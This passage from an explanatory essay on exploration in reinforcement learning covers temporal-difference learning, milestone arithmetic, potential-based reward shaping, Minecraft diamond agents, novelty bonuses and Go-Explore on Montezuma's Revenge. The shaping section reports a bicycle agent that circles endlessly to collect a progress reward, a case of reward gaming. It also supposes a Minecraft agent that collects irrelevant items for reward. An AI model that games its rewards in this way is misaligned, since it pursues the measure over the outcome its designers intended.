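But the same effect can arise without that knowledge if the situation varies from one episode to the next. Suppose the target's position depends on something the agent observes at the start, such as the target's velocity, and the agent must learn to respond to it. While its responses are still wrong, its misses vary widely, and in some episodes it hits the target by chance. Similarly, an archer who always shoots too far left will never hit a fixed target but may sometimes hit one that moves about. The agent can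 learn from these chance hits.

In the model, the agent's responses at first become more wrong in the direction of the remaining error, until the spread of its misses matches its distance from the target. The average error then shrinks at roughly the faster, cubic rate. This requires the situations to vary so much that the agent adjusts its responses far more quickly than its average aim. The agent must also start further from the target than the target's effective radius, or extra spread would not help. Even then, the learning time is polynomial in distance but still exponential in the number of dimensions. Vastola and Rajan attribute the exponential growth largely to how their reward formula scales.

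### How one late reward spreads backwards

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, the standard method for handling late rewards. The agent uses its value function to predict the final reward at every step and treats a change in that prediction as an immediate reward. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of chess, where a move that raises the predicted chance of winning counts as a success straight away.

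Suppose a task has five situations in a row. In each, one button takes the agent to the next situation and the other ends the episode with nothing. The correct button in situation 5 earns a reward of 1. All the value estimates start at zero, and after each step the agent updates the estimate for the situation it has just left:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate).

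The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the agent predicted. When an episode ends, the estimate for the next situation counts as zero. The table shows the estimates after each of five consecutive successful episodes.

| Successes so far | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Situation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
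| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |

On the second success, situation 4 gains value because it leads to situation 5, which already has value. The value spreads back one situation per success until it reaches the start.

Suppose that in the sixth episode the agent presses the correct button three times and then the wrong one in situation 4. The final reward is zero, so a method that used only this reward would count all four presses as part of a failure. The temporal-difference errors for the four presses are +0.16, +0.31, +0.31 and −0.81. An agent that uses these errors to adjust its policy becomes more likely to make the three correct presses and less likely to repeat the mistake, even though it earned no reward.

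An agent can spread the reward backwards without temporal-difference learning. If it waited until the end of the episode and moved all five estimates halfway towards the final result, each would reach 0.5 after one success. Sutton says that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, learned from final outcomes in this way. Temporal-difference learning adds a separate judgement on each step.

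### Sutton's ten-year goal

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the Turing Award winner, Patel asked how an AI could learn from something like founding a startup, which might pay out once in ten years. Sutton answered with temporal-difference learning. A chess player who takes a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move. Similarly, a founder who makes progress thinks "I'm more likely to achieve the long-term goal", and this rewards the steps along the way.

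This handles the delay well, but it assumes that the founder's predictions are already somewhat accurate. A chess program in self-play gets wins and losses from its first games, so it can learn what winning positions look like. A founder hasn't sold hundreds of companies, and must judge progress from other knowledge. Sutton's proposed agent would also learn a model of the world from everything it senses, not just rewards. That could teach it how to reach a situation, but not that an unrewarded situation is worth reaching.

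Temporal-difference learning does not shorten the wait for a first success when an agent has no prior knowledge, because the agent's estimates stay at zero until then. That wait averages 32 episodes in the five-situation example and about 10¹⁸ episodes with sixty situations.

When moves are penalized, the estimates can even mislead the agent before its first success, as in *Pitfall*. *EUBRL* (2025) introduced a purer case called LazyChain. The agent starts in the middle of a chain and loses a point with every move, so it may stay put if it explores too little.

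### Finding a reward and learning to repeat it

DeepSea has a similar trap, a small penalty for each move to the right. An experimenter can also use the task to separate two stages of learning by recording when an agent first reaches the goal and whether it keeps reaching it.

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, compared A2C, DQN and Disco103, a learning rule that a computer search had discovered, at depths of 12, 14 and 16 rows. Each algorithm had 15 runs at each depth, making 135 runs across the three. In another 300 runs, 100 at each depth, the agent chose actions at random and did not learn. Every run lasted about 12,000 episodes.

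In the table, "found" means the agent reached the goal at least once. "Final" is its success rate near the end of training, averaged over all runs except the best and worst.

| Depth | Random actions | Disco103 | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | found in 100 of 100 | found in 11 of 15; final 52% | found in 15 of 15; final 89% | found in 13 of 15; final 74% |
| 14 | found in 75 of 100 | found in 6 of 15; final 0% | found in 12 of 15; final 0% | found in 5 of 15; final 8% |
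| 16 | found in 32 of 100 | found in 0 of 15; final 0% | found in 5 of 15; final 0% | found in 3 of 15; final 0% |

The results of the random runs can be checked against the predicted odds of finding the goal. If success at depth N requires N correct choices, its probability is 2^(−N) per episode, and 12,000 episodes should find the goal in about 95, 52 and 17 of 100 runs. The actual counts were clearly higher. If success requires one fewer correct choice, the probability is 2^(−(N−1)) and the expected counts are 99.7, 77 and 31, very close to the results. Luo warns that the task as implemented differs from the idealised 2^(−N) model. One possible reason is that getting from the first row of a grid to the last takes one move fewer than the number of rows. The probability of success still falls exponentially with depth. The counts imply a probability of about 1 in 8,700 at depth 14 and 1 in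 31,000 at depth 16, a ratio of 3.6 compared with the predicted 4.

At depths 14 and 16, the learning agents found the goal no more often than chance, and Disco103 and DQN found it less often. The small penalties for moving right probably explain this. An agent that moves right half the time loses about 0.005 per episode. In separate runs at depth 16, A2C's average return near the end was −0.0049, so it was still acting almost at random. DQN's was −0.00025, which matches an agent that had learned to go left and moved right only through its remaining 5% of random actions. Disco103's was even closer to zero. Both DQN and Disco103 had learned to avoid the penalty, which made them less likely to find the goal than when they started.

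Finding the goal also did not ensure that the agent learned to reach it reliably. At depth 14, A2C reached the goal in 12 of 15 runs but had a final success rate of zero. At the rate that fits the random runs, 12,000 episodes of random play contain about six successes at depth 12 but only one or two at depth 14. A single success may change the policy too little. If it raised the probability of each of 13 required choices from 50% to 55%, the chance of success would rise from 1 in 8,192 to about 1 in 2,400. The agent would still face a long wait for the next success, and the penalty for moving right would discourage the moves it needs in the meantime.

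The separate runs suggest that being able to reuse a success also matters. At depth 14, Luo recorded a success for A2C in seven of 15 runs, but none of those seven ended with a reliable solution. DQN had a recorded success in five runs, and four of those ended with a reliable solution. A plausible reason is that DQN stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, while A2C uses each batch once and discards it, though the DeepSea runs did not test this directly.

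## How intermediate rewards shorten the search

An intermediate reward can split one long search into several short ones. In the sixty-step task with four actions, only one sequence earns the final reward. If the agent also receives a small reward after every ten correct steps, random exploration finds the first of these rewards about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly a million. The reward then strengthens those ten actions. Once the agent repeats them every time, it only has to search for the next ten, which takes about another million attempts. The six stages together take 6 × 4¹⁰, or about 6.3 million attempts, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁶ without intermediate rewards.

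For a task of N steps with A actions at each step and a milestone every k steps, random exploration needs about (N/k) × A^k attempts instead of A^N. The number of attempts then grows linearly with the length of the task and exponentially only with the distance between milestones.

| Steps between milestones | Attempts needed | Time at one attempt per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (final reward only) | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁸ years |
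| 30 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 73 billion years |
| 20 | 3.3 × 10¹² | about 100,000 years |
| 10 | 6.3 million | 73 days |
| 5 | about 12,000 | 3.4 hours |
| 1 | 240 | 4 minutes |

If the milestones are unevenly spaced, the agent spends almost all of its search time on the widest gap. With eight gaps of five steps and one of twenty, it needs about 1.1 × 10¹² attempts, or 35,000 years.

The formula also assumes that an agent can reliably return to a milestone it has reached. Suppose the milestones are ten steps apart and the agent performs each learned step correctly with probability q. It must then get fifty learned steps right before it can search for the sixth milestone. If q is 99%, the total rises from 6.3 million attempts to 8.2 million, and if q is 90%, to about 310 million. If q is 25%, the rate expected from pure chance, the total is back at 10³⁶, so milestones don't shorten the search unless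 the agent learns from them. One success is often too little to learn from, as the DeepSea runs showed, but even if each stage took a hundred successes, the total would be at most 630 million attempts.

### The weasel program

Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, gave the best-known demonstration of this effect in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He asked how long a monkey would take to type one line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. The line has 28 characters, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. Dawkins then wrote a program that starts with a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the line, and repeats the process from that copy. In one run it produced the line after 43 generations. The first version of the program took about half an hour.

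The program is so fast because it scores every correct letter separately. In the milestone formula, k is 1, and a monkey that found the letters one at a time, in order, and kept each one would need an average of only 28 × 27 = 756 attempts. If the program scored only whether the entire line was correct, all wrong strings would score the same, and it would again have to search 10⁴⁰ strings.

The program can score partial success this way only because it contains the answer from the start. Dawkins acknowledged that this makes the example misleading as a picture of evolution, which has no distant target and selects only for survival and reproduction in the present. It is misleading for reinforcement learning too, because designers who can already write down a sequence don't need an agent to find it. The milestones therefore have to come from something other than a copy of the solution.

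### Where intermediate rewards come from

Some tasks provide intermediate rewards, such as the points in many video games. But game makers choose these points to entertain players, and earning them may not bring an agent closer to the outcome a researcher cares about.

Designers can also add their own rewards, which is called reward shaping. They rarely know the full solution, but they often know something about it, such as the direction of the goal or the tools a job requires.

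A third method moves the starting position instead of adding rewards. If the agent begins ten steps before the end of the sixty-step task, it finds the final reward after about a million random attempts. When it can finish reliably from there, the designer moves the start back another ten steps, and the agent has to find only those ten because it has already learned the rest. The total is again 6 × 4¹⁰ attempts. This method requires some way to place the agent in the middle of the task, such as a simulator that can load saved positions, and a person or program must have already reached those positions.

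### Potential-based shaping

An added reward can change which behaviour is best. In a well-known case reported in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward each time around.

In the corridor with sixty positions, for example, suppose that reaching the end earns 10 and ends the episode, and that the designer adds 1 for every step to the right. An agent that walks straight to the end earns 70. One that alternates between right and left for 3,600 steps earns 1,800 and never reaches the end. Better learning would not help, because the second agent is behaving optimally under the rewards it receives.

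Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that cannot cause this. The designer first assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising situations. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ by taking action a, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

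Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down a reward for each step of delay. The theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1, when the extra reward is the change in potential. Over an episode, these changes add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, whatever route the agent took. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, all policies receive the same total from shaping, so their ranking does not change. In the corridor, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward is then +1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left, so going back and forth adds nothing.

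Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, any added reward not based on a potential can make a bad policy optimal in some task, so using one safely requires more knowledge of the particular task. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to such rewards, and described how to build potentials from distances or subgoals.

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how long an agent takes to find it. A potential that is the same everywhere satisfies the theorem but provides no guidance. At the other extreme, the designer could set each situation's potential to the reward a perfect agent would collect from there. In a deterministic task, every best action would then score zero and every other action less than zero, so the agent could identify the best action at each step by trying each one once. But a designer who could calculate that potential would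 already have solved the task.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based rewards act exactly like prior knowledge. An agent that receives them makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Osband and colleagues' exponential lower bound depended on estimates that start out equal and stay equal until the first reward. Shaping removes that condition, and how much it helps depends on how accurate the designer's guess is.

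### The effective horizon

Most tasks lie somewhere between a combination lock and a weasel program. The effective horizon, which Laidlaw and colleagues calculated or bounded for their 155 deterministic tasks, measures where a given task lies. They define it through a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, which chooses one action at a time:

1. From the current situation, GORP lists every possible sequence of the next d actions.
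2. It plays each sequence m times, acts at random for the rest of each episode, and averages the total reward.
3. It adopts the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

In a task with A actions and T steps, GORP uses T² × A^d × m steps of experience. That equals T² × A^H, where H = d + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding a perfect policy.

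For a combination lock with a single reward at the end, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a reward, it is close to 1, apart from terms that grow very slowly with the task's length. It stays the same if the agent receives all those rewards together at the end of the episode, because GORP plays every episode to the end. This agrees with the earlier finding that a late reward is a much smaller obstacle than a rare one. For a lock with a milestone every k steps, the effective-horizon formula gives an A^H of roughly (N/k) × A^k, again ignoring the slow-growing terms, so the milestone arithmetic is a special case of that formula.

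Real games fall in between. For the first fifty steps of *Freeway*, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, Laidlaw and colleagues put the effective horizon at 10.2 or less. With three actions, that gives a bound of about 180 million steps of experience. The learning algorithms PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the bound is more than a hundred times too high. It is still far lower than the bound based only on the length of the task, which is about 10²⁵ steps.

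To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues compared several predictions with PPO's performance. The correlation in the table shows how well each measure ranked the tasks that PPO solved. The typical error is the median factor by which the predicted amount of experience was off. The last column shows how often each measure correctly predicted whether PPO would find a perfect policy within five million steps.

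| Prediction based on | Correlation | Typical error | Success predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions and length of task | 0.24 | 72 billion times | 63% |
| Number of states, actions and steps | 0.26 | 20 times | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 times | 86% |
| DQN's performance on the same task | 0.77 | 2.3 times | 85% |

PPO solved 95 of the 155 tasks, so always predicting success would have been right for 61% of them. The effective horizon was much more accurate, and it ranked the tasks about as well as another learning algorithm's results did. Its advantage was smaller for DQN, where its predictions were right for 86% of tasks. Predictions based on how long random play needs to try everything were right for 85%, and always predicting success would have been right for 75%.

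Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether the effective horizon could predict the benefit of shaping. They added potential-based rewards to their 33 grid worlds to make 77 versions. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A simpler measure, which counts how many steps ahead an agent must look and ignores all later rewards, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. The effective horizon is a good guide to how hard a task is, but a weaker one to how much a particular set of intermediate rewards will help. Calculating it also requires a complete map of the task, which is rarely available where a prediction would be most useful.

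GORP returns to a situation by repeating the actions that led there, which works only if the same actions always have the same results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption by adding a 25% chance at each step of the 155 tasks that the agent's previous action would repeat in place of the one it chose. In more than half of the tasks, an agent could still earn at least 95% of the best possible score by always choosing the action that led to the highest average score when followed by random play.

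They also replaced GORP with an algorithm called SQIRL, which trains a neural network on random episodes. The network estimates the average reward for situations that resemble earlier ones, so the agent doesn't have to return to exactly the same place. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the tasks where PPO and DQN both did, and in none of the tasks where both failed. In some other tasks, PPO or DQN succeeded and SQIRL did not, so PPO and DQN sometimes do more than improve on random play by looking a few steps ahead.

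### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Minecraft* has a longer chain of milestones than most of these benchmarks. Players dig and build in a randomly generated world of blocks, with diamonds deep underground. To mine a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ore and a furnace to smelt it. Mining the ore requires a stone pickaxe, and mining the stone requires a wooden one. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

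In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained an agent called DreamerV3 on this task, using rewards from an earlier research competition. The agent receives 1 point for each of twelve items: the diamond, three pickaxes (wood, stone and iron), and the other materials and equipment a player needs on the way, such as a log, a crafting table, a furnace and an iron ingot. Each item earns a point only once per episode, and an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or half an hour of play.

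Even with twelve milestones, an agent exploring at random would never reach the first, collecting a log, because breaking a block can require holding down a mouse button for several hundred steps. An agent choosing at random among 25 actions would hold it for 400 steps with probability (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Hafner and colleagues therefore followed earlier researchers and made blocks break within a few steps. If three presses in a row are enough, the chance is 1 in 15,625, which is achievable in an episode of 36,000 steps. They also kept the competition's simplified crafting, in which a single action makes an item.

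With those changes, standard algorithms made substantial progress learning from scratch. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, reports average scores after 100 million steps of 5.1 for PPO, 6.3 for Rainbow and 7.1 for IMPALA. Some of these agents made iron pickaxes, but none found a diamond.

DreamerV3 averaged 9.1. It learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what its actions will lead to, and trains on the model's predictions. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within the 100 million steps, enough for about 2,800 full-length episodes. But at the end of training, the agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

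This is good evidence that an agent can begin with random actions and reach a very distant reward by way of nearer ones, without any human play. However, the designers took the twelve milestones from the game's known recipes, so the agent never had to discover that a furnace was worth making. The result supports the reply to the objection only for tasks where someone can provide such a list.

Later agents relied more on human knowledge. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes an agent that used suggestions from GPT-4 to guide its exploration and scored higher than DreamerV3 over the same number of steps. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the game. It used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and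 broke blocks at normal speed.

Dreamer 4 also used easier starting positions. It practised inside its world model, starting each run from a moment in the recordings, so it could work on later milestones without first reaching them on its own. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Practice produced better results than imitating the recordings alone, with larger gains on the harder milestones.

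*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Mirror, the system it introduced, found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4 when trained on recordings that included the players' actions. A second version is more relevant to the objection because it received no rewards and no record of the players' actions. It was the first agent to make an iron pickaxe under those conditions.

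The second version combines two neural networks. One, trained on videos of people playing, generates a short video of what should happen next. The other starts untrained and predicts which keys and mouse movements would make that happen. The agent carries out the predicted actions with some random variation, and the second network learns from the results.

When the agent reaches something it has never done, such as breaking its first block, it guesses the wrong action and nothing happens. The first network then keeps proposing the same next step until a random variation turns out to be the right action. The agent needs luck for only one short stretch at a time, as in the milestone formula. The videos serve the same purpose as intermediate rewards here, because they bring the agent back to the point where it is stuck.

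Language models that already know the game's recipes get much further, but they also struggle at the widest gap. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models one hour of game time and ready-made tools for actions such as mining and walking. In one condition, the tools could locate any nearby ore, even behind solid rock, while in the other they could use only what the agent had seen. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76–94% of runs when the tools could locate hidden ore, but in only 32–40% when they could not. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached one in 72% of runs without that help.

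| Agent | What it learned from | Controls | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | its own play, with twelve milestone rewards | 25 simplified actions | 0.4% of episodes |
| Dreamer 4 | recorded human play, with rewards for milestones | mouse and keyboard | 0.7% of episodes |
| Mirror, trained on recorded actions | recorded human play | mouse and keyboard | nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate |
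| Kimi K3.1 Pro | general training as a language model | ready-made tools | 72% of runs |

The last row is not comparable with the others, because the tools do most of what the other agents had to learn. But the experiment by Yi and colleagues isolates the cause of the remaining failures unusually well. In two of the models, letting the tools detect ore through rock, with nothing else changed, closed 93–96% of the score gap between the two conditions. The agents knew they needed a diamond and how to mine one, but they had no sign of progress while looking for it. Doubling one model's time did not make up for this.

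Agents have since got further in the game than diamonds. In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* described a group of agents that finished it without using any server commands.

### When intermediate rewards lead the wrong way

Potential-based shaping prevents endless loops, but it can still steer an agent into a dead end. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and a wall stands in the way. The agent earns rewards for walking up to the wall, then loses some of that reward when it moves away from the goal to get around it. The detour is still the best policy, as the theorem guarantees, but the agent has learned early on not to move away from the goal.

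An agent that has learned to approach the goal can explore worse than one that has learned nothing. If an agent must take ten steps in a row away from the goal, with two actions to choose from at each step, a random agent does this once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that has learned to approach the goal, and picks a random action 5% of the time, moves away with probability 2.5% at each step. Until its policy changes, its chance of taking all ten steps is about 10⁻¹⁶, roughly ten trillion times lower than the random agent's. Small penalties have the same effect in DeepSea and *Pitfall*.

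Other milestones are harmless in themselves but don't help the agent reach the final reward. A designer who didn't know the recipe for an iron pickaxe might reward a *Minecraft* agent for every new type of item it obtains. The agent could then spend its whole episode collecting flowers and making wooden furniture, earning each reward as intended but getting no closer to a diamond. The milestone formula counts only the milestones on the route to the final reward, so it leaves out the time an agent spends on others.

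The rules for the diamond task give a point for each item only once per episode, so that an agent can't keep earning points by chopping wood. But some recipes require several of the same item, and the agent has to gather all but the first without any reward. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a compromise in which the agent earns a reward for each item it needs until it has enough.

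DreamerV3's rewards also included 0.01 for each heart of health the agent regained and a penalty of 0.01 for each heart it lost. Without the penalty, an agent could have earned points indefinitely by injuring itself and recovering. The penalty makes the reward proportional to the change in health, which is the form that Ng and colleagues' theorem supports, apart from discounting and what happens when the agent dies.

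## Exploring without any reward

When nobody can supply a list of milestones, an agent has to explore before it has received any reward. Researchers have tested this kind of exploration mostly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in an underground pyramid.

### The first key

The first reward is a key worth 100 points. The explorer starts on a platform in the opening room and must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump to another platform, climb down a second ladder, get past a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and jump for the key. Touching the skull or falling too far costs a life. Reaching the key takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). To finish the level, a player must visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms, collect three of its four keys and save two of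 those three until near the end.

The controller offers 18 actions, so there are about 7 × 10⁸⁷ sequences of 70 decisions. Many of them reach the key, because small differences in timing often don't matter, so you can't judge the difficulty of the search from this number alone. The scores are better evidence. Human testers averaged 4,753 points, while random play averages 0. DQN, the early deep Q-network, also averaged 0 in the comparison by Lintunen and Machado, after five runs of 200 million frames each, or about 39 days of play per run at 60 frames a second. DQN uses ε-greedy exploration, so the lower bound for random deviation applies to it until it finds the key.

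*Pitfall* is harder still, with only 32 treasures in its 255 rooms. Because of its penalties, random play averages −229 and DQN −338, compared with 6,464 for the human testers. Standard algorithms still do poorly on both games when given more experience. According to Uber, several scored 2,500 or less on *Montezuma's Revenge* and zero on *Pitfall*, with up to 22 billion frames.

### Paying the agent for novelty

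A novelty bonus gives the agent something to learn from before the first key. In the simplest version, the agent counts its visits to each situation s and adds to its reward

bonus(s) = β / √N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits so far and β sets the size of the bonus. The fourth visit to a place earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth a tenth as much. As the bonus near the start shrinks, going further becomes the more rewarding choice.

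In the sixty-position corridor with resets, an ideal novelty seeker would reach the end after about 975 steps on average, compared with about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ for random exploration. It would walk to the furthest position it knows and press a button it has not tried there. It would guess wrong about thirty times, and after each wrong guess it would have to walk back from the start to where it was.

Counting fails on a video game, because the exact same screen seldom appears twice and nearly every count would be one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. A statistical model of the screens seen so far assigns a new screen the probability ρ. The model then trains on that screen once and assigns it a higher probability, ρ′. If the model were simply counting, with N sightings among n screens,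 ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving those two equations for N gives the pseudo-count

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a screen once more hardly changes its estimated probability, the screen must already be familiar, and its pseudo-count is high. The estimate is useful because a screen that merely resembles earlier ones also gets a fairly high count. With this bonus, an agent based on DQN reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level within 50 million frames, compared with two for the same agent without it.

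Random network distillation, the method behind OpenAI's curious agent, dispenses with probabilities. Burda, Edwards and colleagues described it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018):

1. The designers create a neural network f with random weights and never train it. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers, f(x), that mean nothing.
2. A second network, f̂, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to predict those numbers.
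3. The bonus for a screen is the squared prediction error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
4. The agent learns from the game's reward and the bonus together.

The second network predicts well only on screens like those it has trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar a screen is. After nearly two billion frames, the agent averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, well above the human average, but −3 on *Pitfall*.

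### Committing to one hypothesis for a whole episode

Osband and colleagues' randomized value functions take a different approach. The agent pays itself no bonus. It draws one plausible guess about the value of every action and acts on that guess for an entire episode. For a task small enough to list every situation, the algorithm is:

1. Before each episode, start from the last step and work backwards. For each action in each situation, collect the results of its n past tries. Each result y is the reward received plus the highest value just drawn for the situation that followed.
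2. Draw a value for the action from a normal distribution with mean Σy/(n + λσ²) and variance σ²/(n + λσ²). Here σ is the assumed noise in each result, and λ expresses how confident the agent was beforehand that the value is near zero.
3. Play the whole episode, always choosing the action with the highest drawn value.
4. Record the results and draw again.

An action the agent has never tried has the widest spread, 1/λ, so its drawn value is sometimes very high. Because each draw depends on the values drawn for the next situation, a high value drawn for a distant action also raises the values of the actions leading there. The agent then heads towards the unfamiliar place instead of moving back and forth at random.

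A neural network cannot easily draw from such a distribution. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) approximated it with several value estimates, each trained on a different sample of the agent's experience. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one estimate at random and follows it until the episode ends. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent reached the first key after 20 million frames, while ordinary DQN had not found a reward after 200 million. But it did not learn properly from its success, and the same failure appeared in Luo's DeepSea runs.

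Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, commits to each behaviour for a shorter time. It learns features of the screen that change slowly during play, such as which of two poorly connected areas the explorer is in. For each of five features, it trains one option, or ready-made behaviour, to increase the feature and another to decrease it. An option has a one-in-five chance of ending at each step, so it lasts five steps on average. A handful of these options can take the explorer to the first key.

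After 200 million frames, Wayfarer averaged 4,187 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and its median run scored 5,108. DreamerV3, the agent that found diamonds in *Minecraft*, averaged 1,829. Two other strong agents without a novelty bonus, Rainbow and IQN, averaged 40 and 0. On *Pitfall*, Wayfarer soon learned options for crossing a deadly puddle and climbing out of holes, yet it averaged −3. It had learned to move through the game without any reward for doing so, but the treasure was still too far away for it to reach.

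### Returning before exploring

Researchers at Uber suspected that agents that seek novelty fail for two reasons, one of which is detachment. Suppose an agent explores half of a western maze, drifts into an eastern one and collects all the novelty bonuses there. The western maze still has unexplored parts, but the agent has already collected the bonuses along the path to them and may have forgotten the way.

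The other problem is derailment. An agent must return to a distant place before it can explore further from there, and its own exploratory actions can take it off the route. If 5% of its actions are random and any one of them would ruin the route, it reaches a point 70 decisions away in only about 3% of attempts.

Go-Explore, the method they built in response, keeps a record of the places it has reached and separates going back from exploring. In the version that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return then explore*, ran on Atari games without telling it anything about them, the steps are:

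1. Choose a saved state of the game, preferring the more promising ones.
2. Restore the simulator to exactly that state.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Shrink every screen along the way to a coarse grey picture. Save the state if the picture is new, or if this route to it scored higher or was shorter than the saved one.
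5. Go back to the first step.

The search does not train a policy. The actions in step 3 are as random as the monkeys' button presses, apart from the repetition, yet the method found routes that scored 24,758 points on average. Random actions therefore only partly explain why earlier agents failed. A random explorer that starts from the furthest point reached so far needs luck only to reach the next point, just as an agent with milestones does. The saved states serve as milestones, and nobody had to know in advance which of them mattered.

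An experiment with a simulated robot arm separates the effect of returning to earlier states from the effect of seeking novelty. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. Neither PPO nor an agent with a count-based bonus found any reward in a billion frames, even though the second agent used the same description of the arm and the object as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves with about a fiftieth as many frames.

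### From a lucky route to a policy

Researchers usually test Atari agents with sticky actions, meaning that a quarter of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A saved sequence of actions soon fails under these conditions. Go-Explore searched without this randomness, so it needed a second phase to train a policy that could handle it.

That phase uses a method from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), in which Salimans and Chen gave an agent one recording of a person playing. As in the sixty-step task, the agent learned backwards from the end. It started just before the end of the recording, and the program moved the start a little earlier each time the agent could score as much as the person had from that point. The person scored 71,500 points in the recording, and the agent learned to score 74,500. Go-Explore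 replaces the human recording with routes it has found on its own.

The policies trained this way averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 6,954 on *Pitfall*, without any game-specific knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried replacing the coarse grey pictures with facts the program read from the screen, namely the character's room and position and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the level and the keys held. The program then favoured states with more keys, and made each level below the highest one reached ten times less likely to be chosen. The averages rose to 1,731,645 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human record was 1.2 million, and 102,571 on *Pitfall*, where the maximum is 112,000.

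Resets are convenient but not essential, because in another version a trained policy returned the agent to each chosen state by playing the game. With the same knowledge of rooms and keys, this version averaged 97,728 and 20,093. The policy could also explore, and late in training it discovered more than four times as many new places as random actions did. Random actions are therefore good enough for short gaps, but a learned skill is better, since an agent that has learned to jump over a skull doesn't have to rediscover the jump in every room.

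### Random search overtakes Go-Explore

For years, nobody beat the score Go-Explore reached on *Montezuma's Revenge* without game knowledge. In February 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus asked what the best such score would be two years later (*What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented*, 2021). The median forecast was about 1.08 million, but the best score was still 43,791.

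Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, overtook it with a method that also explores by random actions and resets. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups:

1. Each copy picks one random action and holds it for a short stretch, typically 5 to 15 steps, with a different random action slipped in 20% of the time.
2. The program looks for the surviving copy with the highest score in each group. Most copies are usually tied, and random network distillation breaks the tie in favour of the least familiar screen.
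3. Every copy that has died restarts from that leading copy's position. If the whole group has died, each copy goes back a few saved positions and tries again.
4. After 10 to 20 rounds, the entire group moves to the leader's position.

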